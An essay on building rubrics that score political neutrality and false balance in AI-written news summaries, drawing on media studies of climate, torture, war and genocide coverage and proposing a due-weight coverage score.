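A company that sells language models to the US government also has to consider the government's definition of neutrality. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so critics can reasonably object that its definition of neutrality is itself one-sided.

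In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card (a description of a model's abilities and test results), and to give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. The office didn't set a minimum score for models, and it gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

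These rules give developers a reason to write down their neutrality target, because vendors can show compliance under the order by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations. The rules are much less helpful for writing a rubric, since the neutrality principle depends on what the developer intended, which a grader can't see in a summary. Many framing problems are also unintentional, as when a model repeats "officer-involved shooting" from a police statement.

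### Turning the rubrics into criteria for summaries

Most of OpenAI's axes concern how an answer relates to the user. For a summary, the relationship to its source usually matters more, so a developer has to replace "the user" with "the article" or "the people quoted in it". The table shows one way to do this.

| OpenAI's axis | Criterion for a summary | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | The summary doesn't belittle the author or one side's speakers. | "The columnist complains about a so-called 'cruel' charge." |
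| User escalation | The summary states a view no more strongly, and no more weakly, than the source does. | The article says the charge "may be hurting some shops", and the summary says it is "devastating the center". |
| Personal political expression | The summary attributes every disputed judgment. | "The council must scrap the charge." |
| Asymmetric coverage | If the summary includes a disputed claim, it includes the reply that the source material reports. | "Police say he had a gun", with no mention of the family's denial. |
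| Political refusal | The summary states the article's main claim. | "The article discusses a controversial traffic policy." |

Applying the invalidation criterion requires comparing how the summary treats each speaker. "Claimed" may be a fair verb for an unproven statement, but if the police "said" and the family "claimed", the summary casts doubt on only the family.

The criterion for escalation must penalize summaries that tone down a source as well as those that exaggerate it. OpenAI's original penalizes an answer that amplifies the user's politics, but not one that tones them down. A summarizer can make either error. Xia and colleagues found browser summaries that added fear to calm articles, while Liscio and colleagues give the example of a summary that reduced a harsh condemnation to "criticized". If a rubric penalizes only exaggeration, training will push the model toward bland summaries.

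Personal political expression is the easiest criterion to adapt to summarization. A summarizer rarely writes "I think", but it often repeats the article author's opinion without attributing it. A grader can detect this by checking whether the summary attributes each judgment to the person who made it.

Asymmetric coverage is the hardest to write a criterion for, because the right criterion depends on the task. OpenAI makes an exception for users who ask for one side, and a request to summarize an opinion column arguably falls under it. An answer about the charge should mention the faster buses, though a summary of the column should not. OpenAI's definition also applies only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, so the grader has to decide which views are legitimate, and accepting too many could lead to false balance.

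Refusals have no close counterpart in news summarization, because models seldom refuse to summarize an ordinary story. The closest equivalent is a summary so vague that the reader can't tell what the article said. In a mild case, Edge's summary was about whether Trump was responsible, when the article argued that blaming him was misleading. A rubric still needs a rule for outright refusals, because a grader that only subtracts points for bias would give an empty response full marks.

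The second police summary shows what the axes miss: "A man who police say was armed died in an officer-involved shooting on Friday after police stopped a stolen car." It doesn't belittle or exaggerate anyone's view, it attributes the claim about the gun, and it isn't vague about the main event. The adapted coverage criterion would catch the missing denial if the grader has the article. But none of the five criteria clearly covers the failure to say who fired, and none covers the choice to mention the stolen car but not the man's children or the yearly count. OpenAI's coverage axis is about omitted perspectives, and these are omitted facts. A rubric for news summaries therefore needs separate criteria for who did what and for one-sided selection of facts.

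The rubric also leaves out order. Anthropic says models would rarely pass if words like "although" had to appear in the same position in both responses, so it left position out. That makes sense for a long essay, where a difference of one sentence hardly matters, but in a two-sentence summary that difference determines whose claim comes first.

Anthropic's criterion for opposing perspectives rewards a response for acknowledging the other side. If a developer applied it unchanged to summaries, it would encourage the model to add counterarguments that the article doesn't contain. For summaries, the criterion should reward keeping the objections and caveats that the source includes.

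The paired method is useful for opinion columns, such as the matching columns for and against the charge, but equal treatment doesn't make either summary neutral. A model that repeats "cruel tax" as fact in one summary and "triumph for working people" as fact in the other would pass because it treated both sides the same way, even though both summaries are slanted. Reinforcement learning could also make a pair more equal by making the better summary worse, so a reward based on pairs has to include the quality of each summary.

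Most disputed news stories can't be made into a fair pair. An opposing version of the police shooting would need different facts, such as a man who was clearly unarmed, and a good summary of those facts should read differently. Swapping names works for some stories, such as when a Republican and a Democratic senator have missed the same number of votes. The two summaries should then differ only in the names.

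A developer can use OpenAI's five slants to vary the request instead of the story, so no one has to invent an opposing event. A user might ask for a summary of "this article about the shooting", "this article about another police killing" or "this article about the officer who stopped a car thief". The three summaries should include the same disputed claims and be equally clear about who fired. Differences between them are easy to find. But a model that wrote the same slanted summary every time would pass this comparison, so the grader also has to compare each summary with the article.

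## Avoiding false balance

A rubric that rewards a summary for covering both sides can make the summary less accurate. The usual fault is false balance, presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence is lopsided. A summary can mention a minority view and still show readers where the evidence lies, as in "Almost every study finds the vaccine safe, though one researcher disputes this." "Researchers disagree about whether the vaccine is safe" is literally true of the same research, but it suggests an even split.

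### How a balance criterion produces it

Suppose an article reports that measles has spread through three schools. Health officials urge parents to vaccinate their children, and near the end a parents' group says the vaccine causes autism, a claim that large studies have refuted. A model writes two summaries:

- Measles has spread through three schools, and health officials are urging parents to vaccinate their children.
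- Measles has spread through three schools, and health officials are urging parents to vaccinate their children. However, a parents' group says the vaccine causes autism.

A grader that awards a point for each viewpoint gives the longer summary two points and the shorter one one point. A grader that checks for an acknowledgment of the other side, as Anthropic's does, would also rank the longer summary higher. Checking the summary against the article doesn't help, because the group did say what the summary reports. Reinforcement learning would then make "however" sentences more common, and the model would usually have material for one because most news articles quote a dissenter.

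The rule that a summary must include the reply to a disputed claim has the same weakness. It works for the police shooting, where nobody has established whether the man held a gun or a phone, but not as well for the measles story, where one of the two claims is false.

### Three decades of climate coverage

Newspapers had this problem long before AI developers did. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, randomly sampled 636 news stories about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to warming. In 52.65 percent of the 340, the reporter gave "roughly equal attention" to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural fluctuations explain all the warming. Another 35.29 percent reported both views but emphasized the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought.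 The rest left out doubts about the human contribution (5.88 percent) or emphasized them (6.18 percent).

Coverage became more evenly divided as the scientific case became stronger. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasized the human contribution. Even-handed stories overtook them in 1990, the year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its first report. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change partly to a small group of skeptics who had become regular sources for reporters. They also cite an earlier study's explanation that a reporter without the time or expertise to check a claim can conveniently quote someone who denies it instead. A grader that sees only the article has much the same difficulty checking claims.

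Interest groups can exploit the habit of presenting both sides. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan by industry opponents of climate action, leaked in 1998, that proposed budgeting $600,000 for media and measuring success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Researchers writing for Nieman Lab say more generally that balance is easy to game. A summarizer that always looks for an opposing view would make the same strategy work again at lower cost.

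The pattern has since faded. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) coded articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that took a position on what causes climate change, 2,397 (90 percent) reflected the scientific consensus, 150 (5.6 percent) were falsely balanced, and 113 (4.2 percent) denied or played down the human role. Some conservative papers, such as Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, were significantly less accurate.

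The decline is clear, but the drop from 53 to 6 percent somewhat overstates it because the later sample covers more countries and includes editorials and letters. McAllister and colleagues note that researchers often cite the 2004 study as evidence of a continuing problem. A developer who designs a rubric around that study could try to correct false balance that the source articles no longer have, while the rubric's balance criterion reintroduces it.

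### What balanced quotations do to readers

One remedy is to quote both sides and tell readers how many experts are on each. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether that is enough. In three experiments, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and were divided on the other five. Some participants also read a quotation from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labeled as such.

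The quotations gave almost no information beyond the counts, so a careful reader would have ignored them. But participants who read them distinguished less sharply between the good films and the divisive ones. The effects were small to medium (0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations), and the largest came from the experiment in which participants couldn't skip the quotations because they had to rate each one first. News readers probably resemble that group, since a vivid quotation attracts more attention than a count.

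Koehler then repeated the test with economics. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Almost all the economists agreed on two of the four statements, and they were divided on the other two. Adding one comment from each side made the economists seem less united, mainly on the statements where they were nearly unanimous. It also made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. These effects were small, accounting for 2 to 3 percent of the variation in ratings. Showing the percentages after the comments instead of before them made no difference.

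*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments in which reading a contrarian view of climate change lowered people's estimates of expert agreement. This happened even when a consensus view accompanied it, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. When participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which says where most experts stand, their estimates did not drop, and some rose.

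Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, ran a similar test with 714 Americans. People who read nothing about climate science estimated that 68.9 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing global warming. The real figure is about 97 percent. Those who read a falsely balanced article estimated 63.5 percent, a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those who read that studies had found 97 percent agreement before reading the same article estimated 86.1 percent.

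These findings don't contradict Koehler's, because the comparisons differ. His control group also saw the counts, so his experiments isolate how much the quotations reduce perceived consensus. Cook and colleagues' control group received no information about the consensus, so the statement gave the other readers new information, which raised their estimates more than the article lowered them. No group read the statement without the article, and such a group might have estimated more than 86.1 percent. Some of the gain may also have been recall, since participants had just read the number they had to estimate. The false balance had no significant effect on whether people accepted that humans cause climate change.

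A summarizer should therefore state the weight of evidence and avoid giving each side a matching quotation. The statement can be brief. Rode et al. (2021) cite a comparison in which plain text and pie charts conveyed the climate consensus better than metaphors did.

Changing the number of speakers on each side seems to make little difference to a debate's effect on viewers. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The debate lowered viewers' intention to get vaccinated about as much with five advocates of vaccination against one opponent as with three on each side. A warning about false balance beforehand reduced this effect, and a direct answer to the opponent's claims reduced it more.

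When all six guests spoke, the researchers divided the same arguments among them, so the opposing case took up as much of the debate as before. The result is therefore not evidence against giving the majority more space. It shows that the number of speakers on each side is a poor criterion for a rubric. It also suggests that a summary that has to mention a false claim should include the rebuttal: "A parents' group says the vaccine causes autism, which large studies have found to be false."

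### Due weight and due impartiality

Wikipedia's neutrality policy bases due weight on how prominent each view is in reliable sources, not on how many Wikipedia editors or members of the public hold it. The policy includes a test by Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder. An editor should easily find a majority view in standard reference works, and should easily be able to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A tiny minority's view doesn't belong in an article, except perhaps one about the view itself. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. The policy also warns that writers can give a view too much weight through placement, detail or juxtaposition, as well as length.

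British broadcasters have a legal duty of due impartiality. According to the regulator Ofcom, "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the program, and broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time. The BBC's guidelines also take into account what the audience is likely to expect. This standard is more flexible than Wikipedia's, but it relies on an editor's judgment and doesn't produce a numerical score.

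The BBC changed how it balances views in its science coverage after a series of failures. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, published a review by the geneticist Steve Jones, who found that the coverage sometimes gave too much attention to marginal opinion. The BBC responded with workshops where, PsyPost reports, its journalists learned that including a wide range of views can itself produce false balance. Koehler notes that in 2014 the Trust told programs to find out which view most scientists supported and to let audiences know.

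The training didn't solve the problem. In August 2017 the former finance minister Nigel Lawson said on the BBC's main morning radio program that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous decade. The presenter didn't challenge this false claim, and Ofcom later ruled that the BBC had broken its accuracy rules. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists in a briefing that they didn't need to include a climate change denier for balance, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the score of a football match.

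### Turning due weight into a score

A developer can turn due weight into a measurable criterion by comparing the share of a summary that each position gets with the share it should get:

coverage score = 1 − ½ × (|*a*₁ − *t*₁| + |*a*₂ − *t*₂| + … )

Here *a*₁ is the actual share of space for position 1, and *t*₁ is its target share. Each set of shares adds up to 1. The formula halves the sum because space that goes to the wrong position counts twice, as an excess for one position and a shortage for another. A score of 1 means every share matches its target, and a score of 0.8 means a fifth of the space went to the wrong positions.

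Koehler's economists can supply real targets. One of his statements was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars. On the panel, 93 percent agreed, 5 percent were uncertain and 2 percent disagreed, so the targets are 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. Consider three invented summaries of a news story about the issue:

- **Even split:** Economists disagree about carbon taxes. Supporters say they reward the least costly cuts in emissions. Critics say that no workable tax could be large enough.
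- **Brief dissent:** Almost all the economists on a university panel say that a carbon tax is cheaper than fuel-economy rules, because it rewards the least costly cuts in emissions. Very few disagree.
- **No dissent:** The same as "brief dissent", but without its last sentence.

The grader assigns each sentence to a position and counts the words. In the even split, the opening sentence takes no position, so it doesn't count. The sentences for supporters and critics have ten words each, so each side gets half the space. In the summary with brief dissent, 27 of the 30 words go to the majority and three to the dissenters.

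| Summary | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Brief dissent | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| No dissent | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |

For the summary with brief dissent, the differences are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. Half their sum is 0.08, so the score is 0.92.

The score penalizes false balance heavily, as it should. The same even split would score higher on a question that divided the panel. Among Koehler's economists, 38 percent agreed that raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 27 percent were uncertain and 36 percent disagreed. An even split between agreement and disagreement would score about 0.73, losing points mainly because it leaves out the uncertain economists.

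But the summary that omits the dissent scores slightly higher than the one that mentions it. Two percent of a 30-word summary is less than one word, so any mention of the dissenters exceeds their target share. Wikipedia's rule would also allow the omission, but the three words "very few disagree" show readers how lopsided opinion is. A developer could avoid penalizing such a mention by treating every score above, say, 0.9 as full marks, and by giving separate credit for accurately stating the weight of evidence.

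Word counts also miss much of what Wikipedia's policy covers, such as placement. Moving the critics to the opening sentence would leave the score unchanged. In Koehler's economics experiment, participants who read the supportive comment first rated the basis for government policy as stronger (3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.87), although order had no significant effect on how much agreement they saw among the experts. The grader also needs a rule for rebuttals. In "a parents' group says the vaccine causes autism, which large studies have found to be false", the last clause should count toward the scientific consensus. Otherwise the grader would penalize a summary for correcting a false claim.

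### Who sets the target

The score's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the targets, though small disagreements about them have little effect on scores. If two people's targets differ only in which position gets 13 percent of the space, their scores for any summary differ by at most 0.13. Suppose a critic thinks the panel overstates the consensus on carbon taxes and sets the targets at 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. The even split now scores 0.58 and the summary with brief dissent scores 0.88, so the summary with brief dissent still ranks higher.

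A consensus can also be wrong or premature, and the targets may then be far off. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned as conspiracy theories any suggestion that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. The next month, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Many news organizations also dismissed the laboratory theory, and *The Washington Post* had called it "debunked" in a headline before the *Lancet* statement. In May 2021, 18 scientists argued in *Science* that both explanations remained viable, and the *Post* corrected its headline. In 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence, while a World Health Organization advisory group found that the evidence favored an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory leak.

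A developer who counted expert statements about the origin of COVID-19 in the spring of 2020 might have set targets of 0.95 for an animal origin and 0.05 for a laboratory origin. A summary that mentioned only the animal origin would have scored 0.95. A developer who looked at the evidence behind those statements might have added "not yet known" as a third position, with targets of 0.50 for animal, 0.15 for laboratory and 0.35 for not yet known. The same summary would have scored 0.50. Trying several plausible sets of targets shows when a score depends this much on the choice of targets, and developers should be reluctant to train on such cases.

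Despite this episode, a summarizer still has reason to give weight to consensus. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that it is rational to prefer the shared view of many experts, other things being equal, because their individual biases can cancel out. But this works only if the experts reach their views at least partly independently. The 27 *Lancet* signatories endorsed a single text, which did not disclose that one of its organizers, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Their signatures were therefore closer to one source than to 27 independent ones. The consensus that humans are warming the climate, by contrast, rests on decades of work by many separate groups.

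Defining the positions more carefully would also have helped. In 2020 many people treated deliberate engineering of the virus and the accidental escape of a natural virus as one theory, although the evidence against engineering was stronger. A better summary at the time would have been "Most virologists who have commented think the virus came from animals, but nobody has identified the source." This gives the majority view most of the space without declaring the question closed. Developers should date their targets and review them as evidence arrives, because a summary that reflects the evidence well when the model writes it can be out of date a year later.

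### Facts, forecasts and values

Due weight works best for questions of fact, such as whether card payments in the city center have fallen since the congestion charge began, because they can be answered from records.

The answer to "Will the charge close shops within five years?" is a forecast. Expert opinion is relevant, but the share of experts who expect an outcome is different from its probability. If nine in ten economists each think there is a 60 percent chance that shops will close, a summary that gives nine tenths of its space to closures makes closures sound much more certain than any of the nine believes. For a forecast, the summary should report the probability or range the experts give, and the target should leave room for uncertainty.

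Due weight is least suited to questions of value. Economists have no special authority on whether it is fair to charge a night cleaner for driving when there is no bus, and the number of people who hold each view matters more for such questions than for questions of fact.

Boykoff and Boykoff's study illustrates the problem with confusing these questions. Besides stories about the cause of warming, they coded 367 stories about what to do about it and found that 78.20 percent gave roughly equal attention to different courses of action, from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They counted this as bias too, because they saw general agreement among scientists that immediate, mandatory action was necessary. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that the study conflates what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is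 sound, because climate scientists can estimate the damage from a given amount of warming, but how much people today should pay to prevent it is partly a question of value. The 52.65 percent figure is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78.20 percent figure.

A single quotation can mix factual claims with value judgments. One of Koehler's statements was that letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare, and 86 percent of the economists agreed. An economist who disagreed commented that efficiency is not the same as welfare, and that surge pricing was "probably a good policy, but some people will lose". That is mostly an objection about who should bear the cost, and it may deserve more space than a share proportional to the 4 percent of the panel who disagreed. A grader should therefore classify a dissenter's claim before applying a target share to it.

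## Deciding what to do when neutral wording and accuracy conflict

Due weight determines how much space a position gets, but a summarizer also has to choose words to describe what happened. Usually the neutral word is also accurate, as when "approved" replaces "rammed through". Neutrality and accuracy conflict in four situations: when one side rejects the accurate word, when a word amounts to a legal finding that the courts haven't made, when a label adds a judgment to an act that a writer could simply describe, and when one side's central claim is false.

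Editors have four ways to handle such conflicts, and they can combine them. The table applies each to a prisoner whom CIA interrogators waterboarded.

| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | Interrogators tortured the prisoner. |
| Attribution | Human rights groups say interrogators tortured the prisoner. |
| Description of the act | Interrogators poured water over the prisoner's covered face to make him feel he was drowning. |
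| Naming the dispute | Human rights groups call the method torture, but the Justice Department says it doesn't meet the legal definition. |

### When one side rejects the accurate word

American newspapers called waterboarding torture for decades, then mostly stopped. For the Harvard student study *Torture at Times*, Desai, Pineda and colleagues (2010) searched the four largest American newspapers for current and older names for waterboarding and coded 668 articles. They recorded separately whether the newspaper itself called it torture, quoted someone else who did, used a softer word such as "harsh", or only described it.

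From 1931 to 1999, *The New York Times* called waterboarding torture, or implied that it was, in 44 of 54 news articles (81.5 percent). From 2002 to 2008, a period that included the debate over American interrogations, it did so in 2 of 143 (1.4 percent), and 45.5 percent of the articles used a softer term. The *Los Angeles Times* went from 26 of 27 articles to 3 of 63. Over the whole period studied, *The New York Times* used or implied "torture" in 28 of 33 articles about waterboarding by other countries, but in 16 of 208 about waterboarding by the United States.

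According to Adweek's *NYT Fires Back Over Harvard Newspaper-Waterboarding Study*, the New York Times called the study misleading because the newspaper's opinion pages had often featured writers who called waterboarding torture. But Desai and colleagues had counted opinion pieces separately and found that about half of those published after 2002 called waterboarding torture or implied that it was. The objection therefore doesn't explain the change in the news reports.

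When the newspaper reversed its policy, its executive editor gave a fuller explanation in *The Executive Editor on the Word 'Torture'* (Baquet, 2014). He wrote that the details of the CIA program had at first been vague, and that "torture" had both a legal meaning and an ordinary one. The newspaper had avoided the word because the Justice Department insisted that the methods didn't meet the legal definition. By 2014 much more was known, and the department had made clear that it would not prosecute anyone over the program. Baquet decided that the newspaper would use "torture" whenever it knew for sure that interrogators had inflicted pain on a prisoner to get information.

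Vague details are a good reason to be cautious in describing what the CIA did, but not to avoid the word "torture" in articles about waterboarding, which the newspaper had called torture for most of a century. The dispute seems to have mattered more than the lack of detail. In 2007 Scott Kraft, an editor at the *Los Angeles Times*, told the New York radio station WNYC that he was reluctant to use "torture" because it had become "a politically charged word".

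The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2014) saw a danger in this reasoning, because a government could make a newspaper drop a word by disputing its meaning. A rubric that penalizes every word one side rejects creates the same problem. Any party to a dispute could reject an accurate description of its own conduct, and the model would learn to avoid that description.

An objection should therefore prompt a check instead of settling the matter. Baquet's eventual rule is a good model because it states the word's ordinary meaning and applies the word when the known facts fit. A developer can add a swap test by asking whether the summarizer would use the word if another country had done the same thing. "Harsh interrogation" fails that test. The best summary for this case combines three of the moves: "Interrogators waterboarded the prisoner, a form of torture that makes people feel they are drowning.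 The Justice Department said it didn't meet the legal definition of torture."

### The "war" with Iran

Editors faced a similar choice in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran retaliated. In March, President Trump called the conflict a "military operation". He said he wouldn't call it a war because "you are supposed to get approval" (Axios, 2026), meaning approval from Congress.

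The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, called the Iran conflict a war. No country had formally declared one, but AP judged that the events fit the dictionary definition (PR Newswire, *AP Style Rules Around the Iran War, Tax Season, Golf and More*, 2026). In earlier conflicts, AP's editors had considered the number of casualties, the intensity of the fighting, each party's involvement and what each country called the conflict, according to an explainer published by the Free Speech Center. A government's preferred term was therefore one factor among several. In June, Fortune (2026) also wrote "Iran war" in its own voice and reported "military operation" as the term Trump preferred.

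This was a sound way to settle it, because Trump objected to the legal consequences of the word, not to the idea that the fighting amounted to a war. Axios also noted that he had recently used the word himself. A summarizer can likewise write "war", and mention the president's term if the story is about the need for approval.

Evidence can't settle some naming disputes, because neither name is more accurate, so a developer needs a rule about who has authority over a name. In January 2025, AP accepted Trump's change of Denali's name to Mount McKinley but kept "Gulf of Mexico". According to Poynter, a journalism institute, AP based its decisions on who had authority over each name. The mountain is entirely within the United States, while the gulf also borders other countries.

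### When a word states a legal finding

In the police shooting, "killed" describes what the officer did, while "murdered" adds a legal conclusion that a summarizer shouldn't state as fact before a court has reached it. "Genocide" raises the same problem because its legal definition requires an intent to destroy a group.

The best-documented disagreement about the word "genocide" concerns Israel's war in Gaza. *Who decides when genocide has occurred?* (Abels and Czopek, 2025), a guide for the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, reports that by the end of 2025 human rights organizations and some genocide scholars had called Israel's conduct genocide, as had half of registered American voters in an August poll. Israel denies the charge, and Abels and Czopek expected the case at the International Court of Justice to take years. NPR (2025) adds that scholars consider it difficult to hold states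 legally responsible for such crimes.

News organizations differ on when to use the word "genocide." *The New York Times* told its journalists to use it in their own voice only in its legal sense, according to a memo published in The Intercept's *Leaked NYT Gaza Memo Tells Journalists to Avoid Words…* (2024). Its editors also wanted "a high bar" for quoting the accusation, unless the speaker made a substantive argument based on the legal definition.

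AP added an entry on genocide to its 2026 stylebook and allows journalists to report the accusation if they attribute it. HonestReporting, a group that criticizes what it sees as unfair coverage of Israel, objects that attribution is no substitute for evidence or legal consensus. In Scotland, *The National* referred to the "genocide of Gaza" in a headline without attribution. Al-Quds' *British press watchdog approves legitimacy of describing the war on Gaza as…* (2026) reports that Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) rejected a complaint about the headline, treating the word choice as a matter of editorial discretion. A spokesperson for the Campaign Against Antisemitism called the decision "ridiculous".

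IPSO's decision means its rules allowed the headline, not that the headline was neutral. Stating plainly that "Israel is committing genocide" or "Israel is not committing genocide" would take a side on the question the court is considering. A summary can instead report that Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths, but a death toll doesn't establish the intent that genocide requires. "Torture" is different because a reporter who knows what the interrogators did, and that they wanted information, knows enough to apply the word's ordinary meaning.

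HonestReporting is right that a bare accusation gives readers no way to judge it. But excluding the accusation would keep them from understanding a dispute that involves governments, courts and half of American voters. A better remedy is to attribute the accusation more specifically, by stating who reached the conclusion and who has yet to rule: "Several human rights organizations have concluded that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. The International Court of Justice has not ruled on the charge." If a court does rule, the summarizer should report what it found, because a finding is a fact even if one side rejects it.

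### When a label adds a judgment to an act

The BBC tells its journalists not to call anyone a terrorist without attribution. Its guidelines, quoted in the trade magazine Press Gazette, describe the word as potentially "a barrier rather than an aid to understanding". They recommend describing what happened and using specific words such as "bomber", "gunman" or "kidnapper". The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reports that the BBC journalist John Simpson defended the rule in 2023 by arguing that it isn't the BBC's job to tell people whom to support and whom to condemn.

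AP and Reuters have similar rules, which ewishart's *Freedom fighter or terrorist?* compares. *The New York Times* decided differently about Hamas's October 7, 2023 attack on Israel. According to The Intercept, its editors considered "terrorist" accurate because the attackers had deliberately targeted civilians, although they didn't require the word in every reference. They also told reporters to avoid "fighters", which suggests a conventional war.

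Both policies are defensible, but description works only if it includes the facts that would justify the label. Replacing "terrorist attack" with "incident" would be as evasive as "officer-involved shooting". "Hamas gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 200 hostages" still omits the main fact "terrorist" would have conveyed, that the attackers deliberately targeted civilians. "Hamas gunmen attacked towns and a music festival in Israel, deliberately killing civilians and taking hostages" includes that fact.

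Attribution can add information too. In a staff briefing described in Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict*, the BBC asks journalists to mention, when they first refer to Hamas, that Britain has banned it as a terrorist organization. The ban is a fact about British law, so a summary can report it without endorsing or rejecting the label.

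Substitute words need checking as well. AP recommends describing "the specific atrocity, massacre, bombing, or assassination", but "atrocity" and "massacre" also express judgments. The Intercept found that between October 7 and November 24, 2023, *The New York Times* used "massacre" 53 times for Israeli deaths and once for Palestinian deaths. The ratio for "slaughter" was 22 to 1. Most of this coverage came before the memo in which editors asked reporters whether they could explain why such a word fit one situation and not another.

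These counts don't prove bias by themselves, because a writer might reasonably use different words for shooting people at close range and bombing buildings. Still, they are lopsided enough to need an explanation. The BBC has faced a similar complaint about consistency. In 2025 its complaints unit ruled against a presenter who had called Hamas a terror group, according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group. Yet The JC found at least three BBC articles that used "terrorist" without attribution, including one about survivors of attacks in London and Manchester. A developer can test a model for this inconsistency by giving it invented reports of the same act by different groups and checking whether the label changes.

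A writer can also keep a disputed label and print the evidence beside it. Press Gazette reports that IPSO cleared a Mail newspaper's "heavily disputed" interpretation of some chants, partly because the paper printed the chants in full on its front page. Readers could compare the label with the words. A two-sentence summary rarely has room for both, and when only one fits, the evidence is more useful than the label.

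### When one side's central claim is false

Attribution works poorly for claims that anyone can check. The British newspaper the *Express* reported that "millions" of people faced an £8,000 "tax raid" from council tax rises combined with a Labour plan to tax private school fees. But the change to school fees would affect fewer than 500,000 families. IPSO criticized the newspaper for taking no steps to verify the number of families, according to Press Gazette.

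Suppose a model summarized this story as "Critics say millions of people face an £8,000 tax raid." The sentence would pass a check against the article and accurately report what critics said, but it would leave readers believing something false. "Critics say" would give them little warning, because writers also use the phrase for claims that turn out to be true. Adding "Labour disputes the figure" would hardly help, since it presents a question of arithmetic as a political disagreement.

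The summary should state the correct figure: "Critics say millions of people face an £8,000 tax raid, but the change to school fees would affect fewer than 500,000 families." Attribution is still needed to show who made the claim. The summarizer can leave out a false claim if it is minor, but not if the story is about that claim.

Newspapers are also responsible for the accuracy of claims they take from a source. The *Mail* has argued that it didn't need to check a story taken from the *Telegraph*'s front page, according to a listing beside Press Gazette's *Express business coverage found to have breached Editors’ Code 12 times*. In *Booth v Daily Mail* (2025), the regulator IPSO found that the *Mail* had breached IPSO's accuracy rule by stating in a headline that one in 12 Londoners is an illegal migrant.

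Repeating an article's inaccurate claim is easier to justify when a user pastes in the article and asks what it argues. Any correction then belongs in a separate note. That justification doesn't apply when a chatbot searches the web to answer "How many families will pay?", because the chatbot chose the article.

### When the facts are still unsettled

Writers need to know a fact before they can state it plainly, and early reports are often wrong. In March 2026, AP began calling Israel's military action in southern Lebanon an invasion, after at least three weeks of ground fighting. By then, Israel had moved thousands of troops across the border, and its officials had said they wanted control of the whole area south of the Litani River and would keep displaced residents from returning for the time being, according to an AP explainer carried by Newsday (2026). AP is also careful with "war".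 According to the Free Speech Center's explainer, it worries that using the word too early could weaken it, so readers might not recognize the significance of an actual war.

Waiting meant that readers got a milder word while troops were already across the border. But a premature label is hard to take back, especially for a summarizer that may repeat it in thousands of answers. In the meantime, the summarizer can write "Israeli troops have crossed into southern Lebanon," which gives readers the main fact without implying anything about Israel's plans.

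Restraint can also become an excuse for saying nothing. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Claude's Constitution*. They want Claude to express no more and no less confidence than it has, even when official bodies disagree, and they call it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people.

For the police shooting, a restrained summary might read "Police say he had a gun, and his family say he was holding a phone. Investigators have not said what they found." A vague one might read "Questions remain about the shooting." Both avoid taking a side, but only the restrained summary identifies the missing fact. A grader can test for vagueness by asking what evidence would change the summary's wording. If the grader can't tell from the summary, it is probably vague.

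### Why an accurate model can look slanted

Correcting false claims can affect a model's slant score. Suppose that, in 100 stories about driving charges, opponents make a checkable false claim in 30 and supporters do so in 10. A summarizer that corrects every false claim will contradict opponents three times as often as supporters. A grader that counts corrections would score the summarizer as favoring the charges.

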